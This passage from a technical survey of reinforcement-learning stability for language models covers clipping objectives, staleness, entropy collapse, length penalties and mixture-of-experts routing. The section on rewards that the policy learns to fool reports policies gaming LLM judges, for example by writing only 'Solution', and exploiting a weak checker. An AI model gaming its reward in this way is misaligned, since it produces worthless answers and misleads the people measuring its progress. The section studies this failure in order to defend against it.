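where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens. If a 1,000-token rollout has become 20 times as likely, $s_i$ is only about 1.003, so the clip range has to be far narrower than PPO's. The averaging also means that one token with an extreme ratio hardly affects whether GSPO clips the rollout. GSPO's developers also recommend it for models with expert routing.

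CISPO, from the developer MiniMax, never drops a token. It caps the ratio and uses it as a fixed weight:

$$\mathrm{sg}\big[\min(\rho_{i,t},\,\epsilon_{\max})\big]\;\hat{A}_i\,\log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

The symbol sg (stop-gradient) means the trainer treats the weight as a constant. When a token in a correct rollout has reached a ratio of 1.5, PPO and DAPO give it no gradient, while CISPO gives it a gradient with a weight of 1.5. As in truncated importance sampling, the cap keeps single tokens from dominating an update, but it doesn't stop the policy from moving further in the same direction.

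Khatri and colleagues compared DAPO, GSPO and CISPO on their 8B model. GSPO and CISPO both reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO, and CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO late in training. But when they used DAPO's objective in their final recipe, the ceiling was about the same as with CISPO, and the model just learned less efficiently. The choice of objective therefore seems to matter most in a recipe with few other protections, as does the FP32 output layer. Lee and colleagues also saw little difference between objectives on a 1.5B model trained on 7,500 problems, where GRPO, DAPO, GSPO and CISPO all averaged between 31.6% and 32.2% on first attempts.

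The objectives differed more in how much tuning they needed. DAPO's ceiling rose and then fell as Khatri and colleagues increased $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$, whereas CISPO gave the same results with caps of 4, 5 and 8. GSPO worked poorly with its published clip range of about $10^{-4}$ and well at $4 \times 10^{-3}$ or $5 \times 10^{-3}$, but several of its runs diverged partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed this on the 8B model, but repeated restarts did not help on a larger mixture-of-experts model, and the researchers found no bug that explained the problem.

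Zheng and colleagues warn that CISPO can be unstable because it never stops a token's gradient. Their runs without clipping support this, since they also capped token weights at 5, which made them similar to CISPO. Khatri and colleagues, however, trained stably with CISPO on both a dense and a mixture-of-experts model. Zheng and colleagues used an FP8 engine and allowed answers about twice as long as Khatri and colleagues did, and either difference could make an unclipped objective riskier. CISPO is a reasonable default for a set-up like that of Khatri and colleagues, but a team with a low-precision engine has reason to test clipping as well.

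### Lag and learning rate

The number of updates since a rollout is an incomplete measure of staleness, because eight small updates may move the policy less than one large one. Song and colleagues varied both the lag and the learning rate, using GRPO without correction for staleness. The engine received new weights every $S$ updates, and the learning rate $\eta$ stayed constant during each run. The table gives the update at which each run collapsed. For the same $S$ and $\eta$, Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters collapsed at the same update.

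| Updates between weight transfers, $S$ | $\eta = 10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on $S\eta$, the product of the lag and the learning rate. Every run with a product of $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ or less was stable, and every run at $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more collapsed. If the lag doubles, the learning rate therefore has to be halved to keep the product the same. Among the runs that collapsed, the time of collapse depended only on the learning rate and was $3.2 \times 10^{-5}/\eta$ updates. If halving the learning rate still leaves the product at $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more, the run collapses after twice as many updates.

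Song and colleagues explain the pattern with a feedback model in which stale rollouts can push the policy further in the direction it has just moved. Because the optimizer rescales gradients, a policy drifting steadily in one direction moves about the same distance per unit of learning rate, until it reaches a region where the objective is no longer a good guide. To check whether stable runs would simply collapse later, they trained the 3B model with $S = 32$ and $\eta = 8 \times 10^{-8}$. According to the formula, the run would have collapsed at update 400, but it was still stable after about 1,400 updates.

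The exact agreement in the table comes partly from coarse measurement, because collapse times can only be multiples of $S$ and most settings had one seed. The boundary also differs between recipes. An 8B Qwen model lasted twice as long as the Llama models at each of the three learning rates that made it collapse. Khatri and colleagues trained at $5 \times 10^{-7}$ with a lag of up to eight updates. That combination fails at update 64 in the table, but their runs continued for thousands of updates with CISPO and a different method of transferring weights. A team can use the rule $S\eta = \text{constant}$ to adjust a working recipe, but it needs to find the constant with a few short runs and then confirm the chosen setting in a full-length run.

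### Learning rate and batch size

A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, so it can support a higher learning rate. Cheng and colleagues searched for a good rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 1,024 rollouts per update, made up of 128 prompts with 8 rollouts each, and settled on $10^{-6}$. They then raised the number of rollouts per prompt to 64, for 8,192 in all, and compared three ways of setting the rate. Scaling with the square root of the batch size worked best:

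$$\eta(B) = \eta_{\text{base}}\sqrt{\frac{B}{B_{\text{base}}}} = 10^{-6} \times \sqrt{\frac{8192}{1024}} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-6}$$

Keeping the rate at $10^{-6}$ made learning slower, and scaling it in proportion to the batch size, to $8 \times 10^{-6}$, made training unstable. The square root matches how averaging reduces noise, since eight times as many independent rollouts cut gradient noise by a factor of $\sqrt{8}$. The comparison covers one model and one increase in batch size, so it supports the rule better than the base rate. Khatri and colleagues used $5 \times 10^{-7}$ at 768 rollouts, where the formula would give about $8.7 \times 10^{-7}$.

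$B$ in the formula is the number of rollouts in each update, not the number sampled at once. If a trainer splits 8,192 rollouts into eight mini-batches, each update still uses 1,024 and the learning rate stays at $10^{-6}$. A single update on all 8,192 can use $2.8 \times 10^{-6}$ and has no staleness from reuse. In an asynchronous system, a higher learning rate also makes the model move further during each update of lag. If Song and colleagues' boundary stayed the same, raising the rate 2.8-fold would cut the tolerable lag by the same factor. Their sweeps varied only the lag and the learning rate, so it isn't known whether the boundary changes with batch size.

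Chen and colleagues found that training metrics fluctuated much less with 1,024 prompts per batch than with 128. Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645 by increasing the batch size from 768 to 2,048, but the model then needed about four times as much compute to reach half its total gain.

### Trust regions

A trust region limits how far the policy may move from the one that generated the rollouts, usually measured by the difference between their probability distributions. PPO's clip is an easily computed substitute that uses only the probability ratio for the sampled token. If that token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the ratio is 2 and PPO stops its gradient, although very little probability has moved. A fall from 0.90 to 0.75 gives a ratio of 0.83, which is inside the usual clipping range, even though 15 percentage points have moved to other tokens.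 *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* therefore proposes a mask based on an estimate of how much the whole distribution has changed, instead of on the ratio.

#### Dropping whole rollouts

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that limits on single tokens can't protect a long rollout, because a change at an early token affects everything after it. PPO also doesn't clip a high ratio when the advantage is negative. Suppose the engine gave a token a probability of 0.001, the trainer gives it 0.9, and the rollout scored below average, so the advantage is negative. The ratio is 900, and the token gets a gradient 900 times the normal size.

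Their method compares the two distributions at every token and drops the rollout if the KL divergence at any token exceeds a threshold. The sequence rejection that Zhong and colleagues tested combined the gaps from all tokens, so a single large gap could go unnoticed in a long answer. In tests on Qwen3-8B-Base, training stayed stable with either a limit of 0.05 on each token's divergence or a limit of 0.001 on the average. Limits twice as high failed when used alone but worked when used together.

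Li and colleagues also found that adding PPO's clip to token-level weights made training less stable, whereas Zheng and colleagues needed clipping. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues clipped the full ratio, which includes the mismatch, while Zheng and colleagues clipped only the change in the trainer's policy. Liang and colleagues saw the same difference with an FP8 engine.

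The method's mathematical guarantee is weaker than it appears. For 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most $10^{-4}$ per token, classical theory allows an error of up to 1,677 in the predicted gain, even though the reward can't exceed 1. Li and colleagues reduce this limit to between 4 and 8, depending on what else is known about the two policies. An update would still need a predicted gain of more than 4 for the guarantee to apply, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

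Masking by the worst token also drops long answers more often than short ones. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the method drops about 10% of 1,000-token rollouts and 55% of 8,000-token ones. Li and colleagues describe variants that adjust for length and advise checking that at least 70% of rollouts pass.

#### A separate limit for each prompt

In *QUATRO*, Lee and colleagues give every prompt its own trust region. For each prompt, they look for the policy with the highest expected reward whose KL divergence from the old policy is at most $d$. The solution is

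$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\lambda_x}\right)$$

where $\lambda_x$ is a number that the trainer calculates from the rewards of the prompt's rollouts, so that the KL divergence comes out at $d$. With $d = 0.01$ and a prompt that the model solves 25% of the time, the target policy solves it about 31% of the time. If an update overshoots the target for a rollout, the gradient changes sign and pushes the probability back. A clip would only stop the push.

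Lee and colleagues compared *QUATRO* with GSPO on the Qwen2.5-Math models. GSPO's reward became unstable when they raised the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ toward $10^{-5}$, or made up to five passes of updates over the same rollouts. *QUATRO* stayed stable in both tests. On the 1.5B model, tightening the limit $d$ from 0.1 to 0.001 lowered first-attempt accuracy from 32.6% to 29.7% but raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts from 63.7% to 68.7%. *QUATRO* uses the ratio for the whole rollout without dividing by length, and this ratio varies enormously for long answers. Lee and colleagues allowed at most 3,072 tokens, so the results may not carry over to long reasoning.

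### Training on very stale rollouts

Several 2026 papers test much longer lags. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) trained Qwen2-1.5B on school mathematics with rollouts 12 updates old. Synchronous training went smoothly at this task, but runs with capped or masked token weights eventually collapsed, and GSPO did not reliably prevent collapse either. The paper's own method, VCPO, monitors the effective sample size, whose standard formula is

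$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the importance weight of rollout $i$. If 100 rollouts all have a weight of 1, the effective size is 100. If one of them has a weight of 50, it falls to about 9, because that rollout supplies a third of the total weight. VCPO ties the learning rate to this number and subtracts a baseline that reduces the variance of the gradient. It remained stable with rollouts up to 128 updates old and matched synchronous training. Such a long lag has little practical use, though, since the gain in speed levelled off at about 10 updates.

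*GAC* (2026) controls gradient alignment during training. With *GAC* at a lag of 16 updates, Qwen3-8B averaged 53.7% on seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.8% for synchronous GRPO, and other methods for stale data scored 4 to 5 points lower. Plain GRPO collapsed at a lag of 32, while *GAC* remained stable. Gradient alignment is related to the drift that Song and colleagues describe, in which successive updates keep pointing the same way. In their runs near the stability boundary, however, alignment rose only shortly before the collapse, so it gave little warning.

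Correcting the ratio still leaves a problem that *COPC* (2026) calls advantage staleness. Suppose a token starts a solution method that the old policy completed correctly 20% of the time but the current policy would complete correctly 80% of the time. The advantage estimated from the old rollouts is then too low, whatever weight the token receives. *COPC* corrects the advantage as well as the weight. On search tasks, it stayed stable while most other asynchronous methods collapsed late in the run, and it was 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO.

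The simplest remedy is to discard old rollouts, but this can bias the training data. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that hard problems tend to have longer answers, which take longer to generate and so become more stale. A strict age limit may therefore remove the prompts the model could learn most from.

### Which methods also deal with numerical mismatch

None of these methods eliminates the mismatch between the trainer's probabilities and the engine's. Their effect on it depends mainly on whether they use the probabilities the engine recorded or the ones the trainer recomputed.

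| Method | What it limits | Effect on numerical mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| PPO and DAPO clipping | Each token's ratio | None with recomputation; with bypass, the mismatch can trigger the clip |
| GSPO | A rollout's average ratio | The same |
| CISPO | A token's weight in the update | Corrects for it up to the cap, if the ratio uses the engine's probability |
| Trust-region masking | The worst token in a rollout | Drops affected rollouts but leaves the cause in place |
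| *QUATRO* | The change in policy for each prompt | None with recomputation |
| Shorter lag | The age of the rollouts | None |
| Lower learning rate | The size of each update | Doesn't repair it, though it can slow its growth |

Experiments confirm that fixing one problem doesn't fix the other. When Zheng and colleagues trained without a mismatch correction, the run collapsed even though its rollouts were fresh. In *Stable Asynchrony*, at a lag of 12 updates, switching to FP16 shrank the mismatch and delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. An asynchronous run with a low-precision engine is exposed to both problems and needs a remedy for each.

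## Collapse caused by entropy, answer length and faulty rewards

Some runs collapse even when the trainer and the rollout engine agree and every rollout is fresh. In many of them, entropy falls so far that the policy stops exploring. Others fail because answers become too short or too long, or because the reward favors bad answers.

### How training lowers entropy

RL raises the probability of tokens in high-scoring rollouts. Whether this lowers entropy depends on how likely those tokens already were. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, give a formula from Cui and colleagues (2025) for the effect of a small update at one point in the text:

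$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}_{v \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(v),\ \Delta z(v)\big)$$

Here $\pi(v)$ is the probability of token $v$, and $\Delta z(v)$ is the change in its logit, the raw score from which the model computes that probability. If a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.50. Raising the likely token's logit by 0.1 lowers entropy by about 0.022, and raising the unlikely token's logit by 0.1 increases it by the same amount.

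A pretrained model's likely tokens tend to be its better ones, so most updates reduce entropy. *ENVS* (2026) reports that Cui and colleagues found the covariance stayed positive throughout training with PPO, GRPO and two related algorithms. The reductions also compound, because each update samples from a policy that the previous one has already narrowed. In Yu, Li and Wu's own runs, the formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between neighboring checkpoints 95.5% of the time, excluding one failed run.

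Once rollouts become alike, they earn the same reward and the gradient disappears. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, work out when this happens to most groups. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, all $g$ rollouts in its group score the same with probability

$$(1-p)^g + p^g$$

A group of eight answers is more likely than not to give no gradient when the success rate $p$ is below 8.3%. At a success rate of 2%, 85% of such groups give none. Doubling the group size only halves the threshold, to 4.2%, so larger groups can't restore learning in a policy whose success rate has fallen far below it.

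Aphale and Liu apply this formula to the average success rate over all problems, and so underestimate the share of groups without a gradient. For example, a model that always solves half its prompts and never solves the other half has an average success rate of 50%. The formula then gives a share of less than 1%, but the true share is 100%.

### What entropy says about performance

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve to the scores of models in training. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives it as

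$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $R$ is the score, $H$ is the average entropy per token, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. If $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.8, the score rises from 0.47 at an entropy of 0.5 to 0.58 at 0.1. It can't exceed 0.60, the value at zero entropy. In this picture, the policy trades entropy for accuracy and stops improving when it runs out. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a theoretical reason for the plateau, which is that low entropy limits the size of the gradient.

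However, a fitted curve doesn't show that low entropy causes the plateau, and later findings conflict. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work in which researchers deliberately minimized entropy and performance improved. Yu, Li and Wu trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six objectives, and the objectives' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. One objective, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but the 7B model still solved 71.0% of the problems in the standard MATH500 test, compared with 77.2% for the best objective. Each configuration had only one seed, so small differences between objectives are unreliable.

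Average entropy is also hard to interpret because it mixes correct and wrong answers. If $p_+$ is the share of rollouts that are correct, then

$$H = p_+ H_+ + (1 - p_+)\,H_-$$

where $H_+$ and $H_-$ are the average entropies of correct and wrong rollouts. Wrong rollouts had the higher entropy in all 12 of the trained models that Yu, Li and Wu compared. Suppose the two values are 0.3 and 0.6. As the success rate rises from 30% to 70%, average entropy falls from 0.51 to 0.39, although neither kind of answer has become less varied. A fall in entropy is therefore a normal part of learning, and it becomes a warning when reward stops rising or more groups have identical rewards.

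### Clip-Cov

According to Cui and colleagues, a small fraction of tokens causes most of the fall in entropy. Their method, Clip-Cov, looks for these tokens by computing

$$c_t = \big(\log \pi(y_t) - \overline{\log \pi}\big)\big(\hat{A}_t - \overline{A}\big)$$

where the bars mark averages over the batch. The value is high for a likely token in a good rollout and for an unlikely token in a bad one. Changing either in the direction its advantage favors makes the policy more certain. As *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes it, Clip-Cov sets the gradient to zero for a small subset of the tokens with high values. A variant, KL-Cov, applies a KL penalty to them instead.

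verl's *Recipe* page for the two methods reports an average score of 45.8 for GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B. Raising the upper clip bound, as DAPO does, gave 47.2, Clip-Cov gave 50.3 and KL-Cov gave 52.2. The gain over GRPO was smaller at 7B, at 2.0 points.

Clip-Cov doesn't prevent every collapse. In Yu, Li and Wu's 7B run, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share that contained a marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because nearly every rollout was wrong, most advantages were zero, and Clip-Cov could no longer use $c_t$ to single out tokens.

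Ordinary clipping also affects entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removed one clipping bound at a time during training on mathematics. Entropy rose without the upper bound and fell without the lower one. A team can therefore counter a fall in entropy by loosening the upper bound or tightening the lower one before adding a term to the objective.

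### Why an entropy bonus can overshoot

An entropy bonus adds $\alpha H$ to the objective, where $H$ is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution and $\alpha$ sets the bonus's weight. It rewards the model for spreading probability over more tokens, whether or not they make sense. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, entropy can reach $\ln 150{,}000 \approx 11.9$ nats, and nearly all of those tokens would be wrong at most points in an answer.

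*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a technical report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University on two vision-language models, describes how an entropy term led to garbled output and eventually to collapse, so the team removed it. They kept a raised upper clip bound, which helped prevent entropy from falling too far. They also found that sampling from the full vocabulary produced less garbled text late in training than sampling only from the most likely tokens. They hypothesize that restricted sampling leaves rare tokens undertrained. The report gives no measurements for these comparisons.

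Verma went through a similar sequence with a search agent based on Qwen3-4B:

| Version | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No entropy control | Entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and learning stalled |
| 2 and 3 | Entropy bonus | Entropy still collapsed with a small bonus and exploded with a large one |
| 4 | Higher upper clip bound | Entropy fell more slowly but still collapsed |
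| 5 | Clip-Cov with a higher upper bound and no bonus | Entropy swung up and down, then drifted from about 0.73 to 0.64 by step 750 |

Verma explains versions 2 and 3 by arguing that the downward pressure on entropy changes during a run while the weight of the entropy bonus stays fixed, so a weight that works at step 50 can be too weak at step 200 and too strong at step 400. An adaptive bonus might avoid this. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* includes a bonus whose weight adjusts to keep entropy above a floor, such as the model's entropy before training.

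The fifth version provides encouraging but weak evidence for Clip-Cov. Verma reports that accuracy on two question sets rose by 8.4 and 5.6 points between steps 500 and 750. If those scores came from the small test of about 36 questions per set, the agent answered three more questions correctly on one set and two more on the other. In a later run with Clip-Cov, the agent did well at first, but then its answers became too short.

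### Regularization for easy and hard problems

Whether an entropy bonus helps seems to depend on how often the model already solves its training problems. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and built two training sets. The easy set had about 6,000 problems that the model solved 30% to 60% of the time. The hard set had about 5,000 that it solved at most once in 16 attempts.

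Without regularization, entropy dropped quickly on the easy set and learning stalled, so a KL penalty with an entropy bonus helped. On the hard set, an entropy bonus alone could make both entropy and answer length explode. Adding a KL penalty could delay or prevent this early instability, but training was more stable and reached a higher reward with neither term. Training on mixed sets was also most stable with neither term.

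A likely reason is that hard problems produce few groups with both correct and wrong answers, so the reward contributes little to the gradient while the bonus acts on every group. Cheng and colleagues applied the two terms only to groups with differing rewards. This reduced the instability but did not remove it, so the lack of a reward signal can't be the only cause. They suggest that the gradient also pushes too strongly toward the rare successes.

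Difficulty is a weaker explanation for the failure of the GLM entropy term, because in a pilot run for those models, accuracy exceeded 90% on more than half of the prompts within 200 steps. The absence of a KL penalty may have mattered more. Cheng and colleagues always pair an entropy bonus with one, whereas the GLM team dropped theirs because it held back the model's abilities. The team doesn't report whether the penalty was still in place when they tested the entropy term.

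The split is a useful starting point for choosing regularization, but it does not cover the range between 6% and 30%. Problems also become easier as the model learns, so the best setting may change during a run.

### Penalties on answer length

Long answers use a lot of compute, so many teams add a length term to the reward. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of applying that term to wrong answers too. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on about 15,000 mathematics problems, sampling 16 answers per problem. In the runs below, the brevity bonus for correct answers had a weight of 0.3, and the length penalty on wrong answers had a weight of $\beta$. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on the test set and averaged 5,553 tokens per answer.

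| Weight $\beta$ | Start of collapse | Accuracy at step 1,200 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, one seed | None | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, another seed | Step 600 | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | Step 600 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | Step 800 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | Step 1,000 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

All three runs with a penalty on wrong answers collapsed, but so did one of the two runs without it. If each run had a 50% chance of collapsing whatever the value of $\beta$, all three runs with the penalty would still collapse one time in eight. A wider comparison gives stronger evidence, because all eight reward designs with a continuous length penalty on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of six other designs. If the penalty made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance about three times in 1,000.

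Group normalization explains how a weight of 0.01 can do so much damage. When every answer in a group is wrong, their rewards may differ only because of length. Suppose four wrong answers have 1,000, 1,010, 1,020 and 1,030 tokens, and the penalty grows with length. Their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whatever the value of $\beta$, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. A trivial difference in length therefore produces a full-sized push toward shorter answers. No advantage in a group of 16 can exceed about 3.9, so Lee and colleagues are wrong to argue that the advantages grow without limit as the lengths converge.

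The brevity bonus has the same weakness in groups where every answer is correct, and such groups are common for a model that starts out this accurate. This weakness could explain the collapse at $\beta = 0$.

The explanation also doesn't fit the paper's formula for the runs in the table. As printed, the formula subtracts $\beta(1 - \ell/L)$ from the reward for a wrong answer, where $\ell$ is the answer's length and $L$ is the length limit, so longer wrong answers score higher. Either the formula has a sign error or the pressure toward short answers in those runs came from the brevity bonus.

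Lee and colleagues' method, ACOER, gives the bonus only to correct answers and measures brevity against the recent average length of correct answers. It raises the bonus's weight by 2% at a time while accuracy holds and cuts it by 5% when accuracy drops by more than two points. With ACOER, the model kept an accuracy of 88.4% with 2,134 tokens per answer. But the plain version of the bonus fails in one run out of two, so it takes several repeats to show that a new version prevents the failure. Plain GRPO with no length term also stayed stable, and its answers still became 26% shorter by step 1,000.

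Responses that are too long cause a different problem. The engine cuts them off before the model gives its final answer, so a sound but unfinished solution scores zero. The GLM team reduced this noise in the reward by inserting a marker that ends the reasoning when it gets too long. The model then has to answer, and the reward reflects what it has worked out so far.

### Rewards that the policy learns to fool

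Some answers are hard for a program to check, so teams use another language model as a judge. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to compare each answer with a reference solution. During one run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while its KL divergence surged. The policy had learned to write only the opening of an answer, such as the word "Solution", which the judge kept marking correct.

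In a test on questions from many subjects, that judge accepted "Solution" as correct 69.2% of the time. A policy whose real answers pass less often than that can raise its reward by writing "Solution" instead of answering. This failure therefore doesn't show up in training reward, but it does in answer length and KL divergence. Among other judges, GPT-4o accepted the word 22.2% of the time and Claude 4 0.9%.

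To build a more robust judge, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples to an existing set of 160,000. Each new example was the first sentence of a model's answer, labeled "no". Judges trained on the larger set accepted almost none of the ten test phrases and agreed with human graders about as well as before. However, the test phrases were fixed in advance, and a policy in training keeps producing new phrases, so it can find a weakness that the test missed.

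One weak reward can also ruin training on tasks whose rewards are sound. In one run the GLM team describes, the checker for science and mathematics was carefully tuned, but the checker for questions about several images was easy to exploit. After step 150, the science reward stopped rising and scores on science benchmarks fell sharply. All the tasks update the same weights, so learning to exploit one checker changes how the model answers other tasks. In other pilot runs, some judges accepted "a correct number between 0 and 10" as the answer to a counting question. The team recommends testing each checker on typical answers from its domain before training.

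### Checking entropy before training starts

Supervised fine-tuning can greatly reduce a model's entropy before RL begins. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems for 1.0 to 5.8 passes through the data, then trained each checkpoint with GRPO for 400 steps. The table gives averages over three seeds. Its last column shows the highest pass@10 (the share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts) reached during RL.

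| Passes | Entropy before RL | Single-attempt score before RL | Peak ten-attempt score during RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

The checkpoint with the best score before RL performed worst during RL, so choosing by score alone would have meant starting from the wrong checkpoint. In a milder example from the GLM report, doubling the length of supervised training raised the score by two points, but the difference did not last after RL.

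Aphale and Liu propose treating a checkpoint as high-risk if its entropy is below 0.18. Entropy before RL had a rank correlation of +0.69 with the peak score. But the single-attempt score, with a correlation of −0.75, was at least as good a predictor once one knew that higher scores went with lower peaks. The threshold also sorts the checkpoints poorly. It flags the one with 1.9 passes, which had the second-best peak, and in the seed used to set the threshold, it misses the one with 3.8 passes, which had the second-worst peak. A second check, for a fall in entropy of more than half between steps 10 and 150 of RL, also misses that checkpoint.

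The measurement covers only the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer. The damage looks smaller in a more thorough evaluation after training, where the model with 1.0 passes solved 59.7% of problems within ten attempts and the one with 5.8 passes solved 55.3%. Both had scored higher before RL. Longer fine-tuning did not cause this harm in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which started with much higher single-attempt scores.

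Aphale and Liu could not repair the worst checkpoint by raising its entropy with label smoothing, which trains the model to leave some probability on every token. The single-attempt score before RL rose to 60.0%, but the peak during RL was only 21.4%. A KL penalty didn't help either. Each test used one seed and one setting, but the label-smoothing result suggests that entropy helps only when the extra probability goes to plausible answers. Low entropy is therefore a reason to try an earlier checkpoint, but RL can still fail when entropy is high.

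### A plain recipe that stayed stable

In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models on about 17,000 mathematics problems with standard GRPO, a simple answer check and a constant learning rate of $10^{-6}$. They used no KL penalty, entropy bonus or length penalty to guard against collapse. Their only addition was to raise the upper clip bound to 1.28.

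The first model trained for 4,380 steps without a collapse or a long plateau, and its average on nine benchmarks rose from 37.7% to 54.9%. Late in training, entropy moved between 1.0 and 1.6 with no lasting trend. Answers shortened from about 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 within the first 1,000 steps, although nothing in the reward favored shorter answers. The same settings worked for the second model, which trained for 3,440 steps.

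He and colleagues then tested two common additions on the first model. A penalty on answers that came within about 4,000 tokens of the length limit lowered the final score on AIME'24 from 55% to 50%. When they also replaced the answer check with one that rejected fewer correct answers, the score fell to 45%. Entropy fell to between 0.5 and 0.6 in both runs. The second result is surprising because the new check should have made the reward more accurate. He and colleagues suggest that the original, stricter check may have taught the model to be more precise, but they did not test this.

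Raising the clip bound was enough to prevent collapse in the runs by He et al., but it only delayed collapse in Verma's search agent, which used a different model, several searches per question and a reward with several components. He et al. say that their smooth curves don't prove simple recipes are always more stable, and that they can't tell whether the settings, the problems or the answer check kept training stable. Both of their models were small and had already learned to reason from larger models' answers, and each run took 32 GPUs about 15 days. The researchers also leave open whether longer training would need some of the techniques they left out.

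## Extra risks in mixture-of-experts models

The stable runs in *JustRL* used small dense models. Mixture-of-experts models have a source of instability that dense models lack, because the sub-networks, or experts, that process a given token can change.

### How a rounding error switches experts

In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small network called the router gives every expert a score for the current token. The layer runs only the $K$ highest-scoring experts and combines their outputs:

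$$o = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\,E_i(h), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $h$ is the layer's input, $z_i$ is the router's score for expert $i$, $E_i(h)$ is that expert's output, and $S$ is the set of $K$ chosen experts.

Suppose $K$ is 2 and the three best experts score 2.000, 1.001 and 1.000. The layer uses the top two, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If a rounding error lowers the second score by 0.002, the third expert takes its place, and a different network's output now gets the 0.27 weight. In a dense layer, an error of that size would change the output only slightly. The switch also changes the input to later layers, where it can cause further switches.

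*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of how often such switches happen. Qwen3-30B-A3B answered 2,048 mathematics problems in a rollout engine, and the trainer then processed the same text with the same weights. About 10% of the routers chose a different set of experts, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two programs' output distributions was about 0.0015, compared with 0.00064 for the dense Qwen3-8B. Tokens whose probabilities in the two programs differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model as in the dense one.

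### Mismatch and drift

In that test, routing differed even though both programs held the same weights. Routing can also drift during training, because each update changes the routers and their inputs. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that a single update to the base version of the same model changed about 10% of the experts activated for a given rollout. The 10% that Ma and colleagues found is a smaller change, because they counted a router as different even if only one of its eight choices had changed.

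Zheng, Lin and colleagues separate the two problems by splitting the importance ratio:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid e_\theta)}{\pi_{\text{rollout}}(y_t \mid e_{\text{rollout}})} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t \mid e_{\text{train}})}{\pi_{\text{rollout}}(y_t \mid e_{\text{rollout}})}}_{\text{mismatch}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid e_\theta)}{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t \mid e_{\text{train}})}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

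Each $e$ stands for the experts that process the token in that case, and the formula leaves out the prompt and earlier tokens. Either factor can change abruptly when the token goes to different experts. Identical kernels, which kept the 30B VeXact run stable, prevent the two programs from choosing different experts but don't address drift.

### Replaying the recorded experts

Routing replay makes the trainer use a recorded set of experts instead of the ones its router would select. In the original version, the trainer scores each rollout with the old weights, records the experts used, and reuses them in every update on that batch. This keeps the choice of experts from drifting between updates but doesn't remove the mismatch with the inference engine. It has no effect when there is only one update per batch.

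Ma and colleagues' version, Rollout Routing Replay (R3), records the experts during sampling:

1. The engine saves the chosen experts for every token and layer.
2. The trainer uses the same experts, both when it recomputes the old probabilities and when it updates the weights.
3. The trainer calculates the weights $g_i$ from its own current scores, so the router can still learn.

In the earlier example, if the engine had used the first and third experts, the trainer would use them too, even though its own scores favor the second.

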